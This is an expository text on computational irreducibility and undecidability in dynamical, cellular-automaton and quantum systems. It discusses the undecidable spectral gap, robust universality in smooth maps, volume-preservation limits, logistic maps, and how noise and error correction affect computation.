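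The quantum system follows a reversible computation from one configuration to the next, so the proof does not depend on specifically quantum effects such as entanglement or interference. Unlike the thermalisation proof, it does not need a series of larger and larger systems. But the law has to act on infinitely many possible configurations, because a computation may use any amount of tape. Individual hitting times can still be calculated or measured, and a general method may exist for some restricted classes of systems.

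### Undecidable properties of infinite materials

The best-known undecidability theorem about quantum matter concerns a material's spectral gap, not its future. The spectral gap is the energy needed to lift the material from its lowest energy state to the next one. A computer can in principle calculate this energy for a finite piece of material, but the theorem concerns what happens as the piece grows without limit. The material is gapped if the energy stays above some fixed positive amount, and gapless if excitations become possible with arbitrarily little energy.

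Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no algorithm can always determine whether a material is gapped or gapless from a complete description of how its particles interact. As Quanta Magazine explains, they designed a flat grid of particles that can represent an entire run of a Turing machine as a quantum superposition of its steps. They then adjusted the interactions so that the material is gapped if the machine halts and gapless if it runs forever. A longer computation needs a larger piece of material rather than more time. In 2020 Cubitt, Pérez-García and other collaborators extended the result to chains of particles. Physicists may still be able to calculate the gap of a particular material, such as copper.

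In 2024 James Purcell, Zhi Li and Cubitt designed a material that changes from one phase to another as a magnetic field grows stronger. It has only one transition, but no algorithm can calculate the field strength of that transition to arbitrary precision. The strength corresponds to Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. Anyone who knew the first n binary digits of this constant could work out which programs of up to n digits halt. We can find better and better lower bounds for the constant by running more programs and noting which ones halt, but no algorithm can calculate how close each bound is.

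## Why is irreducibility hard to state in the language of classical dynamics?

Mathematicians who study smooth motion ask whether a resting state or an orbit is stable, how fast nearby trajectories separate, how many different trajectories there are, and where the motion settles in the long run. These properties don't measure how much calculation it takes to find a later state. Irreducibility compares the number of steps a system takes to reach a state with the number needed to calculate that state, but continuous motion, such as a planet's orbit around the Sun, has no steps to count.

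### Motion without steps

To count steps in a smooth motion, we have to define a step. We could record the system's state at regular intervals, such as once a second, or each time it crosses a chosen surface, as Moore did with the window that his particle passes through. Either way, the flow becomes a map that takes each recorded state to the next.

The length of a computation can vary greatly depending on how it is measured. *Computability and Beltrami fields in Euclidean space* (2021) describes a smooth flow on the plane in which a drifting particle simulates a universal Turing machine. To move this flow onto a sphere, the construction keeps the particle's paths but changes its speed along them. Each successive step of the machine can then take longer, so elapsed time can grow faster than the number of steps.

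The states cause a similar difficulty. Positions and velocities are real numbers with infinitely many digits, so no computer can read an exact starting state or write out an exact later one. The amount of computation needed depends on how we describe the starting state and how many digits of the answer we want, and the equations of motion specify neither.

### Chaos and entropy do not measure the work

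The Lyapunov exponent looks like a natural measure of difficulty, but some strongly chaotic systems are trivial to calculate. A standard example is Arnold's cat map, which moves the points of a square by the rule

(x, y) → (2x + y, x + y),

keeping only the fractional part of each number. At each step, it stretches distances about 2.618 times in one direction and squeezes them by the same factor in another. Its Lyapunov exponent is therefore ln 2.618, or about 0.96. An error of one part in a trillion grows to the size of the whole square in about 29 steps.

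Someone who knows the exact starting point can still calculate the millionth state without calculating the ones before it. From (0.1, 0), the state after t steps is the fractional part of (F(2t + 1)/10, F(2t)/10), where F(k) is the kth Fibonacci number. The fractional parts depend only on the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers, which repeat every 60 places. Dividing 2,000,000 by 60 leaves a remainder of 20, so the last digits are those of F(20) = 6,765 and F(21) = 10,946, and the millionth state is (0.6, 0.5). Cotler and Rezchikov (2024) remark in *Computational Dynamical Systems* that specialists regard strongly chaotic maps of this kind as completely understood.

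Topological entropy is no better at identifying irreducible systems. It measures the exponential growth rate of the number of trajectories that an observer with limited precision can tell apart. If this number doubles at every step, the entropy is ln 2. Every continuous flow on a closed surface has zero topological entropy, including the universal flow on the sphere. Other universal systems have positive entropy. As an example, *The Computational Capacity of the Logistic Family* (Rojas and Yampolsky, 2026) cites a class of Turing machines analysed in *Topological entropy of Turing complete dynamics* (Bruera, Cardona and colleagues, 2024).

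| | Zero entropy | Positive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Has an excellent shortcut | Steady rotation of a circle | Cat map |
| Universal | Flow on the sphere | Some Turing machines |

Attractors describe only where the motion ends up. The universal machine with a countdown clock, described earlier, always ends up blank, but finding its state before then can take an enormous amount of computation.

### Changes of coordinates can hide the work

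In dynamics, two systems count as the same if a change of coordinates turns the trajectories of one into those of the other. If f and g are the two maps and h is the change of coordinates, then h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x, where h is continuous and has a continuous inverse. Such systems have the same entropy and the same periodic orbits. The definition puts no limit on how hard h is to calculate.

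A change of coordinates can therefore remove all the computational work from the law. The automaton described earlier that works through hard problems forever never repeats a row, so we can name each row by its step number. The law for this run is then n → n + 1, and finding a late state takes one addition. But turning n back into a row of cells takes as much work as before. The reverse change of coordinates turns a simple counter into a system that is very hard to predict.

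Physicists often simplify a problem by changing coordinates. An integrable system has enough conserved quantities for us to choose coordinates in which some stay fixed and the others are angles that increase at steady rates. For a planet orbiting the Sun, one multiplication gives the angle at any time, and a few rounds of approximation turn this angle into a position. Such coordinates provide a shortcut only if converting them to positions is quick, as it is here.

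Statements about computation are sure to remain true under translation only if we restrict the translation. Zwirn's theory requires it to be fast in both directions, which is enough to preserve irreducibility. A weaker condition, that the translation is computable, can be enough to preserve universality.

### The coding problem

The same difficulty arises when we ask whether a physical system simulates a computer. Without limits on the encoder and decoder, almost any system can simulate any computer, as in the earlier example of the stone on a shelf.

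Cotler and Rezchikov give the example of a map of the unit square, f(x, y) = (x/2, y), which halves x and leaves y unchanged. They number all the possible configurations (tape, head position and internal state) of a universal Turing machine. The encoder represents configuration n by the point (1, 1/2ⁿ). For example, configuration 7 starts at (1, 1/128), and after three steps the point is at (1/8, 1/128). The decoder reads the 7 from y and the 3 from x, runs the universal machine for three steps from configuration 7, and outputs the result. This output is always correct, but the decoder does all the computing, since the map only stores n and counts the steps.

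The encoder can also do the computation itself, leaving nothing for the system to compute. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, describe the extreme case in which the initial state already contains the final result, so the system only has to stay as it is. They also show that many systems can be read as carrying out infinitely many different computations, depending on the decoder.

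Philosophers know this as the triviality problem. Hilary Putnam, John Searle and David Chalmers have debated whether a rock implements every finite computer program. Computer scientists usually address the problem by limiting the time or memory the encoder and decoder may use. Wolpert and Korbel suggest polynomial time as a practical limit, but note that it may be too strict when the system can do much harder computations.

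### Watching for a signal

An earlier solution avoids a general decoder. In *Decidability and Universality in Symbolic Dynamical Systems*, Delvenne, Kůrka and Blondel (2004) imagine a person who has no pencil or paper but can watch a physical system. The person can remember only a fixed amount and can distinguish only finitely many kinds of state at each moment.

One definition of universality applies to systems whose states are sequences of symbols, usually infinite, and whose laws are computable. The user specifies only finitely many symbols of the starting state, which leaves a set of possible starting states. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no tape, then monitors the system and signals when a certain pattern appears. The question is whether at least one state in the set leads to the signal. A system is universal if deciding such questions in general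 is as hard as the halting problem.

If the user can specify only finitely many symbols of the starting state, they cannot write a whole computation into it for a plain shift to read out. Restricting the observer to a finite automaton rules out the trick that made the halving map look like a computer.

Delvenne and colleagues proved that several kinds of system cannot be universal in this sense. These include systems in which small errors stay small forever, and systems with the shadowing property, meaning that a calculation with a small enough error at every step always stays close to some true trajectory. Smale's horseshoe has this property, although it is chaotic.

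The proof for shadowing gives an algorithm that decides whether any trajectory leads from block U to block V by running two searches at once. The first looks for a true trajectory from U to V and finds one if it exists. The second tries smaller and smaller error sizes δ, looking for one at which even approximate trajectories cannot get from U to V. For each δ there are only finitely many small blocks to check. If no true trajectory exists, the shadowing property guarantees that the second search eventually succeeds.

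Some researchers had suggested that computation needs behaviour at the "edge of chaos", neither simple nor chaotic. Delvenne and colleagues found a counterexample that is both chaotic and universal. Its states are sequences of 0s, 1s and a separator, and its law is a shift along the sequence. A block of n 1s may be followed by a gap of 0s and another 1 only if program n halts in less time than the gap is long. Any permitted piece can follow any other after a separator, which makes the system chaotic. Another 1 can appear before the next separator if and only if program n halts, so deciding whether one can appear means deciding whether the program halts. Delvenne and colleagues proposed "edge of shadowing property" as a more accurate phrase.

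This example also shows that a system can be universal without being irreducible. Because the law is a plain shift, anyone with the starting digits has the same perfect shortcut as for the horseshoe. The only difficulty is finding out which sequences the system allows.

### Following a machine step by step

Cotler and Rezchikov's definition covers smooth systems and requires the system to follow every step of the computation. Let T be the update rule of a Turing machine, and let s be one of its configurations. The decoder D reads certain physical states as s, and Cₛ is the set of all these states. The encoder must produce a state in Cₛ. The map f simulates T if

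D(f^τ(Cₛ)) = T(s) for every configuration s.

We can start the system anywhere in Cₛ, let it run for τ steps, and decode the result to get the machine's next configuration. The number τ, called the slowdown, may vary from one configuration to another. For continuous motion, τ is a length of time, so only the machine needs discrete steps.

The encoder and decoder must each work within a time limit that depends only on the length of the configuration. This excludes the halving map. If the universal machine is in a configuration that never changes, the halving map's decoder still has to run the machine for longer and longer to arrive at the same short answer, so it cannot meet any such limit. Ordinary Turing machines cannot read exact real numbers, so Cotler and Rezchikov use idealised machines that can add, multiply and compare real numbers in single steps.

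A simulation is robust if every set Cₛ has some thickness and the encoder's state lies in its interior, so that small errors in the starting state don't change the simulated computation. The permitted error may differ between configurations and may shrink towards zero as the tape gets longer. This is a weaker requirement than tolerating noise of a fixed size at every step.

To define universality, Delvenne and colleagues ask whether at least one state in a block leads to a signal, while Cotler and Rezchikov require every state in a region to follow the machine. Wolpert and Korbel point out that the usual definition for the fluid computers in the previous section requires only that the particle enter a region exactly when the machine halts, so the particle's motion need not reveal the machine's output or intermediate configurations.

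None of these definitions defines irreducibility, since a universal system may simulate other machines very slowly. Wolfram's 1985 argument applies to a smooth system only if the slowdown is modest and the translation is quick.

### A universal map of a disc

Cotler and Rezchikov proved that robust universality is possible. They constructed a smooth map of a disc that simulates a universal machine with no slowdown. The encoder and decoder take time proportional to the length of the configuration.

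Moore's method represents each configuration as a point with coordinates in base three. The new construction replaces the points with small rectangles. If there are n digits on one side of the dot, the corresponding side of the rectangle has length 1/3ⁿ⁺¹. With twenty digits, this is about 10⁻¹⁰, so on a disc with a radius of one metre, the rectangle would be about as wide as an atom. The map stretches, squeezes and moves parts of the disc so that each rectangle lands on the one for the machine's next configuration.

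If the machine this map imitates is efficient, the 1985 argument applies to the map. So no method can find the right rectangle after t steps, for every starting configuration, in time polynomial in the length of that configuration and the number of digits in t. A smooth system described by just two numbers can therefore lack the kind of shortcut the cat map has.

When the machine writes on a blank cell, its tape gets longer and the next rectangle has to be smaller. The map must therefore compress some parts of the disc.

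### Why preserving volume prevents universality

Cotler and Rezchikov proved that this compression is unavoidable. A volume-preserving map on a space of finite total volume cannot be robustly universal, or even robustly simulate a machine that adds one mark to its tape at every step.

To see why, let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be the successive configurations of the counting machine, which are all different. Because the simulation is robust, the region for s₀ contains a small ball of some volume v > 0. As the system runs, this ball moves into the region for s₁, then the region for s₂, and so on. These regions cannot overlap, because the decoder assigns each state only one configuration. The map preserves volume, so each image of the ball also has volume v. After N steps, the ball and its images fill a total volume of (N + 1)v. If the whole space has volume V, this total cannot exceed V, so the system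 can reach at most V/v different configurations. The simulation could run forever only if the images shrank, which the map does not allow.

For example, if the ball takes up a millionth of the space, the machine can go through at most a million configurations. The same argument applies to any machine that never stops producing new configurations, including every universal machine on some of its inputs. It also applies to the area-preserving disc map that Cardona and colleagues used for their steady fluid flow, so their construction cannot be made robust in this sense.

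In a volume-preserving system of finite volume, every robust computation must eventually halt or repeat itself. Cotler and Rezchikov add that if we could calculate an explicit lower bound on the size of each region from the length of its configuration, we would know how long to wait for one or the other, and the halting problem would be decidable for every machine the system can simulate. They leave finding such a general bound as an open problem.

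### Frictionless mechanics

Hamiltonian mechanics represents the state of a frictionless system as a point in phase space, which has one axis for each position coordinate and one for each momentum. By Liouville's theorem, the system's motion preserves volume in this space. If walls limit the positions and a fixed energy limits the momenta, the total volume available to the system is finite. A frictionless machine with a fixed number of parts in a closed box therefore cannot be robustly universal.

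This applies to Moore's particle, which moves at constant speed between walls. It can be universal only if the encoder places it at exact points.

The theorem restricts only unlimited computation in a fixed system. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described a computer made of frictionless billiard balls, in which the presence or absence of a ball at a certain place represents a 1 or a 0. With suitably placed walls, the balls can carry out any given logic circuit. A circuit has a fixed size, so the argument about volume does not rule this out.

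If each configuration of such a system must occupy a region that fills at least a fraction 10⁻²⁰ of phase space, the system can have at most 10²⁰ configurations, or about 66 bits of memory. Adding balls adds memory, but an unlimited tape would need infinitely many parts or infinite space. The theorem also does not apply to a system with friction, such as a damped pendulum, because it does not preserve volume in its own phase space.

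The theorem also leaves Moore's question about the three-body problem open. Three gravitating bodies can fly arbitrarily far apart, so the phase space available to them has infinite volume.

For integrable systems, Cotler and Rezchikov's result holds even if the total volume is infinite, because the conserved quantities confine each trajectory to a limited region. These systems can still store information. For example, the size of a frictionless pendulum's swing never changes, so it can represent a number, but the pendulum cannot keep adding one to that number.

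### Structurally stable systems

Cotler and Rezchikov also proved that a large class of chaotic systems cannot be robustly universal. Their theorem covers all maps in the class that Smale named Axiom A, which includes the cat map and all other structurally stable maps of its kind. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change in its law gives a system with the same dynamics, up to a continuous change of coordinates.

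The proof relies on a universal machine's ability to store any number of different messages, for example by simulating a machine that does nothing. Robust simulation gives each message its own region of states, which the map eventually carries back into itself. These regions have some thickness and never overlap.

Smale showed that the recurring motion of an Axiom A system splits into finitely many separate pieces, and that every trajectory approaches one of them. Since a message's region has some thickness, we can shift the starting point slightly within the region until its trajectory follows one that comes arbitrarily close to every point of a piece. The trajectory keeps returning to the region, and the region includes its own boundary, so it contains the whole piece. A system with k pieces can therefore keep at most k messages apart.

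In a simple case, a ball rolls through thick syrup on a surface with five valleys. The valley where it stops can record one of only five possible messages.

The cat map is even more restricted because it eventually spreads every region across the whole square. The region for any starting configuration must then overlap the region that means "halted". All the states in the starting region have to decode to the same configuration, so the machine must have halted by then. The cat map can therefore robustly run only computations that always halt.

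Cotler and Rezchikov found an explicit time limit for computations by structurally stable maps of a line segment. If the slowdown is constant and the decoder takes time proportional to the length n of the configuration, any computation that halts does so within about D^(2ⁿ) steps, where D is a constant. For D = 2 and n = 10, this is 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸. Unlike the busy beaver numbers, this limit is computable, so the halting problem is decidable for these machines.

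### How typical is universality?

Moore conjectured in 1998 that no finite-dimensional system can be universal if it is structurally stable, or typical in any other reasonable sense. A system is finite-dimensional if a fixed, finite list of numbers describes its state. *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation* (Akhlaghpour, 2020) explains why this would matter for real systems. If a universal system is structurally unstable, an arbitrarily small error in its equations can completely change its behaviour, even with no noise and infinite precision, so nobody could build such a system or expect to find it in nature. According to Akhlaghpour, every finite-dimensional system then known to be universal lacked structural stability, and nobody had disproved the conjecture.

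The Axiom A theorem confirms the structurally stable part of the conjecture, at least for maps and under Cotler and Rezchikov's definition of robust simulation. It does not settle what typical systems can do. Smale and others had hoped that most smooth systems were Axiom A, but by 1970 mathematicians knew this was false.

Cotler and Rezchikov therefore conjecture that a generic smooth map cannot be robustly universal. A property is generic if there is an infinite sequence of open, dense sets of maps such that every map belonging to all of them has the property. A set is dense if it contains maps arbitrarily close to any given map, and open if any small enough change to a map in the set keeps it in the set.

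They proved a version of this with two extra assumptions, that the slowdown is constant and that the regions shrink in an orderly way as the configurations get longer. The proof starts with a universal machine that loops without reading the far parts of its tape, so those parts can hold any string of symbols without affecting the length of the loop. As the strings get longer, their regions shrink to single points, all with the same period. There are uncountably many infinite strings, so there must be uncountably many such points, but a generic map has only finitely many points of each period. If the slowdown can vary, the periods may grow without limit and the argument fails.

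### The logistic family

Rojas and Yampolsky were able to answer the question for one famous family of maps,

x → ax(1 − x),

where x lies between 0 and 1 and the parameter a lies between 0 and 4. It is a standard model of a population that grows when small and declines when overcrowded. They always start at x = 0.5 and record a 1 when the later values are at least 0.5 and a 0 when they are smaller. With a = 3.9, the values are approximately 0.975, 0.095, 0.336, 0.869, 0.443 and 0.962, so the record begins 100101.

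To use the map as a computer, an observer translates each question into a word of 0s and 1s by a fixed, fast rule. The answer is yes if the word ever appears in the record. A parameter a is Turing-complete if, for some observer, these questions are as hard as the halting problem. Anyone answering them may look up as many digits of a as needed, so an uncomputable value of a does not by itself make the questions hard.

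Rojas and Yampolsky proved that for almost every a, an algorithm can answer all such questions in polynomial time. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have total length zero, so a value of a chosen at random between 0 and 4 has probability zero of being an exception.

The proof uses an earlier theorem about these maps, which says that for almost every a, the values either settle into a repeating cycle or wander densely over one or more intervals. If they settle into a cycle, the record eventually repeats, so it is easy to search. If they wander densely, the record contains every word produced by some small range of starting points in those intervals. Comparing a word with the beginning of the record shows whether it is possible. In the simplest case, with only one interval, deciding whether a word of 100 symbols ever appears takes only about the first 100 symbols of the record and some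 10,000 comparisons.

For some exceptional parameters, the map is Turing-complete. Rojas and Yampolsky chose a so that, after a fixed beginning, the record lists the coded numbers of halting programs in the order an endless search finds them. The parameter a is computable, but calculating its digits requires running the search. Since much of the computing has already gone into choosing a, it is debatable how much of it the map does.

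In this family, universality requires chaos. If the topological entropy is zero, either the values settle into a cycle whose length is a power of two, or a equals the value, about 3.57, where chaos begins. At that value the record is 10111010…, which we can produce by starting with 1 and repeatedly replacing every 1 with 10 and every 0 with 11. We can easily decide which words appear in this record, so the map at the onset of chaos is not universal. This is further evidence against the idea that computation happens at the edge of chaos.

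### A system can lack both universality and a shortcut

These theorems do not provide shortcuts. Wolfram thought that class 3 automata such as rule 30 might be irreducible without being universal, and the results on smooth systems do not exclude this combination.

The argument about volume, for instance, puts an upper bound on how many configurations a system can visit but gives no faster way to find a particular one. A system with 10²⁰ possible configurations that visits a billion per second could run for more than 3,000 years before repeating.

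Rojas and Yampolsky's result on logistic maps also concerns a different task from finding a late state. Their method can quickly decide whether a short word will ever appear in the record, but to find the millionth symbol it follows the map through every step up to that point, using about two million binary digits of precision. When a = 4, the formula xₜ = sin²(2ᵗθ), where x₀ = sin²θ, gives the state at time t directly. Nobody knows a comparable formula for most other values of a.

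The cat map has a good shortcut, but we still do not know exactly what it can compute. Cotler and Rezchikov ask whether a suitable encoder and decoder could make it solve every problem in P, or even in NP. The regions that represent configurations can have complicated shapes unrelated to the directions in which the map stretches. They also ask whether a gas of hard balls in a box could serve as a computer if we interpreted its states in the right way. They expect the answer to be no in some sense, but nobody has proved it.

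## Does the limit survive noise and finite size?

Undecidability disappears in a system with finitely many possible states, and noise usually removes it from a system described by a few numbers. In both cases, prediction can still take a lot of computation. In systems with unlimited space, error correction can protect a computation from noise, and some questions about long-run behavior remain undecidable.

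### Finite systems must repeat themselves

A closed ring of N two-valued cells must repeat itself within 2ᴺ steps, so simulation can settle whether a given pattern ever appears. But for N = 300, a computer running 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years to complete 2³⁰⁰ steps.

The simulation takes little memory, since the computer stores only the current 300 cells and a 300-digit binary counter that shows when to stop. The question therefore belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

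For a universal rule that can simulate other machines without using too many cells, predicting whether a given symbol will ever appear on a finite ring is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. If a machine solves such a problem using S squares of tape, the rule can simulate it on a ring whose size is polynomial in S, with the symbol appearing exactly when the machine answers yes. A fast method for predicting these rings would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, which few experts think possible.

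### Noise erases the distant digits

Moore's particle stores its tape in the digits of its position. Suppose its window is one metre wide and a disturbance shifts the particle by up to 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, on every circuit. In base three, the digit k places from the dot contributes about 3⁻ᵏ metres to the position, so the noise scrambles the digits beyond about the 21st, which represent the tape cells more than about 21 cells from the head. If the machine writes a symbol, moves farther away than that and later returns, it reads a random symbol.

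Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, report a folklore conjecture that all undecidability in dynamics comes from this kind of fragility and never occurs in "real" systems. To test it, they let an adversary change any symbols more than n squares from a Turing machine's head before each step, and ask whether some choice of changes would make the machine accept its input. This question is decidable for a fixed n, because only the 2n + 1 squares around the head matter. A machine with ten states and three symbols has 10 × 3⁴¹, or about 4 × 10²⁰, configurations to consider when n = 20.

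They then let the noise shrink towards zero. They call a system robust if arbitrarily small noise does not add to the states it can reach, and they prove that an algorithm can always decide whether a robust system reaches a given target. The algorithm runs the same two searches as in the proof about shadowing, one for a true trajectory to the target and one for a noise level at which even noisy trajectories cannot reach it.

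However, some systems remain undecidable under vanishing noise. Asarin and Bouajjani took a map of the plane that simulates a Turing machine and added a height, which starts at 2 and stays there without noise. If the machine halts, the system stops. If the height falls to 1, the state jumps to the target. Noise of size ε can lower the height by almost ε at every step, so it can bring the system to the target after about 1/ε steps. Noise of any size can therefore do this if the machine runs forever, but if the machine halts, the system stops before sufficiently small noise can lower the height to 1. Deciding whether arbitrarily small noise can bring the system to the target thus requires deciding whether the machine runs forever, which is undecidable.

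Small errors in the law lead to a similar result. In *Deciding Robust Instances of an Escape Problem for Dynamical Systems*, Neumann (2025) studies whether a point ever leaves a given region. His algorithm encloses the trajectory in small boxes and calculates where the boxes go. If a box lies wholly outside the region, the point escapes. If the boxes lie inside the region and the map carries all of them back into themselves, the point stays forever. Otherwise the algorithm repeats the calculation with smaller boxes. Neumann proved that it finishes whenever the answer would stay the same under every sufficiently small change in the problem, and that problems on which it finishes lie arbitrarily close to every other problem. But some problems lie exactly on the boundary between escaping and staying, and on those the algorithm runs forever with no sign that it will never finish.

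### Random noise and long-run statistics

If the noise is random, we can ask how often the system visits each region in the long run. A weather forecaster may be unable to say whether it will rain on Wednesday, but can still give a fairly accurate range of temperatures for a date next year. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) use this example in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* to distinguish chaos from undecidability. Such long-run statistics can be computed for many chaotic systems, but for some noiseless maps of a line segment, no algorithm can calculate them.

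Noise can make a system's long-run statistics computable. Suppose a map sends a state x to f(x), and noise then moves it to a random point within a distance ε. If the states stay within a bounded region, then for almost every ε an algorithm can provably calculate all the basic long-run distributions, and every other long-run distribution is a mixture of these. With bell-shaped noise and a suitable map, there is only one such distribution. Calculating it more finely than the noise level takes time polynomial in the number of extra digits, because the noise smooths out the map's complicated structure below that level.

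*Noisy Turing Machines*, by Asarin and Collins, studies a machine in which every symbol on the tape has a probability ε of changing at each step. For any fixed ε above zero, the probability that the machine accepts its input is computable. If the machine's table contains any route to a halting state, random changes under the head will eventually lead it there, so the machine halts even if the original program would run forever. Simulating all possible runs for long enough gives the acceptance probability to any desired precision.

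Yet the limit as the noise level ε goes to zero can be uncomputable. Asarin and Collins built a timer from a head that moves right along a blank tape until it meets a symbol that noise has written. This takes around 1/√ε steps, or about a million when ε is 10⁻¹². Meanwhile, the machine runs a program on three copies of its tape and corrects errors by majority vote. It accepts if the program halts before the timer stops, and otherwise rejects. As the noise gets weaker, the timer runs longer, and the probability that the machine answers the halting problem correctly approaches 1. But no algorithm can compute in general how weak the noise has to be.

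### How much memory noise leaves

Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019), in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, express the effect of noise as a limit on memory. They define a system's memory as the most information, in bits, that its state at one step can carry about its state at the next:

memory = max I(Xₜ; Xₜ₊₁),

where I is Shannon's mutual information and the maximum is over all probability distributions of the state Xₜ. For a point on a segment of length 1 with noise ε, this is about log₂(1/ε) bits. Noise of 10⁻¹⁰ leaves about 33 bits.

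Their thesis is that a system with s bits of memory, even if it runs forever, can only solve problems that a computer could solve using memory polynomial in s. This is a postulate about physical systems in general, but they proved a version of it for smooth maps with a fixed number of dimensions and bell-shaped noise. They also showed that the bound is nearly the best possible, because a system with 1/ε distinguishable states can do computations that need about log₂(1/ε) bits.

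Thirty-three bits can distinguish about ten billion states, few enough for an ordinary computer to list. Each further coordinate of the same precision adds 33 bits, so ten coordinates need 330 bits, more than the ring of 300 cells needs. The long-run behaviour of a system described by ten numbers could therefore be decidable, but working it out by listing the states would take far too much computation.

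Prediction can remain computationally hard even when a system is robust to noise, as a recent theorem confirms. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, considers systems whose answers to questions of length n stay the same under noise of size 2^(−q(n)), where q is a polynomial. Earlier work had shown that the problem of determining what such systems can reach is in PSPACE, and Blanc proved that it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

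The proof encodes a Turing machine that uses S squares of tape, writing its symbols as the digits 1 and 3 in base four and a blank as 0. Any two different configurations are at least 4^−(S+1) apart. An error can grow fourfold when the head moves, but the head stays within the S squares, so the error grows by a factor of at most about 4ˢ. Errors also add up over the run, whose length is at most exponential in S. If the noise is weak enough, one configuration is therefore never mistaken for another. For ten squares the gap is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the proof requires noise below 10⁻²⁷. The permitted noise shrinks towards zero as S grows, so no fixed level of noise would allow an unlimited tape.

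### Correcting errors with more cells

All these limits apply to systems that store more information by dividing a fixed space more finely. A cellular automaton can instead store more by using more cells, without greater precision. In 2012 Braverman and his co-authors conjectured that noise destroys uncomputable behaviour in every finite-dimensional system, but they accepted this kind of exception, noting that an ordinary computer with unlimited storage is robust and has infinitely many dimensions.

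The cells still need a way to correct errors. According to Gács's *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, if every cell has a small, fixed probability of error at each step, a finite automaton always eventually loses the information about its starting state, but an infinite one need not.

The obvious way to correct errors is to have each cell on a square grid copy the majority among itself and its four neighbours. This removes isolated errors but not large islands of them. A cell at the corner of a square island has two neighbours inside the island, so three of the five cells in its majority, including itself, are wrong. The corner cell therefore stays wrong, and the square never shrinks.

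Andrei Toom found a rule that works, in which each cell takes the majority state among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Suppose an island of wrong cells lies inside a right-angled triangle whose slanted side faces north-east. Any wrong cell along the slanted side has correct neighbours to the north and east, so it becomes correct at the next step. A correct cell just outside either of the other two sides stays correct, because at most one of its northern and eastern neighbours is wrong. The triangle therefore shrinks from its slanted side at every step, and one 100 cells wide disappears within 100 steps. Toom proved that, if the noise is weak enough, new errors never overwhelm this process.

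Gács and John Reif used Toom's rule to protect any one-dimensional automaton from noise. *Quasicrystalline Gibbs states in 4-dimensional lattice-gas models with finite-range interactions* (2025) describes their construction, which stores a copy of the automaton's row of cells at every point of an infinite plane. At each step, Toom's rule first corrects each cell by comparing it with the matching cells in neighbouring copies, and then every copy applies the original rule. The resulting three-dimensional automaton computes reliably even though each cell makes errors at a constant rate.

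A one-dimensional automaton has no room for such a plane of copies. Many researchers believed that every one-dimensional automaton with this kind of noise must eventually lose all information about its initial state, a claim known as the positive rates conjecture. Gács refuted it in 1986, as *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity* (2025) recounts. In his automaton, each block of cells simulates a single cell of a second, more reliable automaton, whose blocks simulate the cells of a third, and so on without end. Each level roughly squares the error rate, so one error in 10,000 becomes one in 100 million at the next level. The hierarchy exists only as data in the cells, so the automaton must also keep repairing it.

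*A reliable Turing machine* (Çapuni and Gács, 2021) achieved the same for a universal machine with a single tape and a single head, which can carry out arbitrarily large computations despite a low, constant rate of error. This is compatible with Asarin and Bouajjani's results because the two kinds of noise differ. Random errors on a tape damage a few scattered cells, which the machine can repair from intact cells nearby. Moving Moore's particle by an atom's width destroys all the distant cells at once, leaving no intact cells nearby to repair them from.

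Error correction also produces heat, because it discards information. Gács points out that every cell of a three-dimensional automaton would need its own path for this heat to escape. Such an automaton therefore cannot grow to arbitrary size in real space.

Making the rule reversible would avoid the heat but rule out this kind of repair. *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (Taati, 2021) proved that under random noise, a block of n cells in a reversible automaton becomes indistinguishable from coin tosses after a number of steps proportional to log n.

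Taati's theorem covers every automaton in which each row has at least one possible predecessor. Rule 30 meets this condition because, for any stretch of a row, we can choose the two rightmost cells of a predecessor freely and work out the rest from right to left, as in Jen's argument about adjacent columns. If noise flips each cell with a probability of 1 per cent at each step, it removes at least 2 per cent of a block's remaining order each time, and the rule can add order to the block only across its edges. Soon, the starting row gives no better forecast of any cell than a coin toss, which takes no computation whether or not rule 30 has a shortcut without noise.

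### Undecidability in noisy and imperfect quantum systems

Error correction allows some questions to remain undecidable despite noise. Douglas and Mghirbi (2026), in *Undecidable quantum storage*, designed a fixed quantum circuit that repeats the same local operations around a ring, with noise affecting every part of the circuit while it runs. They proved that no algorithm can always determine from the noise rate whether larger rings can preserve a quantum bit for longer and longer.

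Each program has its own interval of noise rates, and the circuit runs the program whose interval contains the actual rate. The circuit copies a test symbol along rows of different lengths and counts how often noise changes it. In one illustration, where each copy has a one in a thousand chance of changing the symbol, a change appears about 3 per cent of the time in a row of 31 copies and about 12 per cent of the time in a row of 127. Comparing such counts lets the circuit respond to the noise rate without anyone supplying it.

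If the program runs forever, the circuit preserves the quantum bit with a fidelity of at least 15/16 for a time proportional to the length of the ring. If the program halts, the circuit erases the quantum bit, and the fidelity falls towards 1/2 after a time that does not depend on the ring's length. Measuring the bit and preparing a new one from the result could also achieve a fidelity of 1/2.

The undecidability does not depend on a perfectly tuned noise rate, because each program has an interval of rates rather than a single value, so a slight change in the rate leaves the answer the same. But the question is about rings that grow without limit, the noise rates are astronomically small, and the procedures that write the quantum bit at the start and read it at the end must be free of noise.

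The undecidable spectral gap of a chain of particles is much more fragile. In the 2020 construction, marker states divide the chain into segments, each of which runs the same computation. A marker adds an energy of 1/2, which almost exactly cancels the −1/2 that a segment contributes. The proof relies on the tiny energy bonus that remains, which is at most 1/2^(2ʷ) for a segment of w particles.

| Particles in the segment | Largest possible bonus |
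|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 6 | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 10 | about 10⁻³⁰⁸ |

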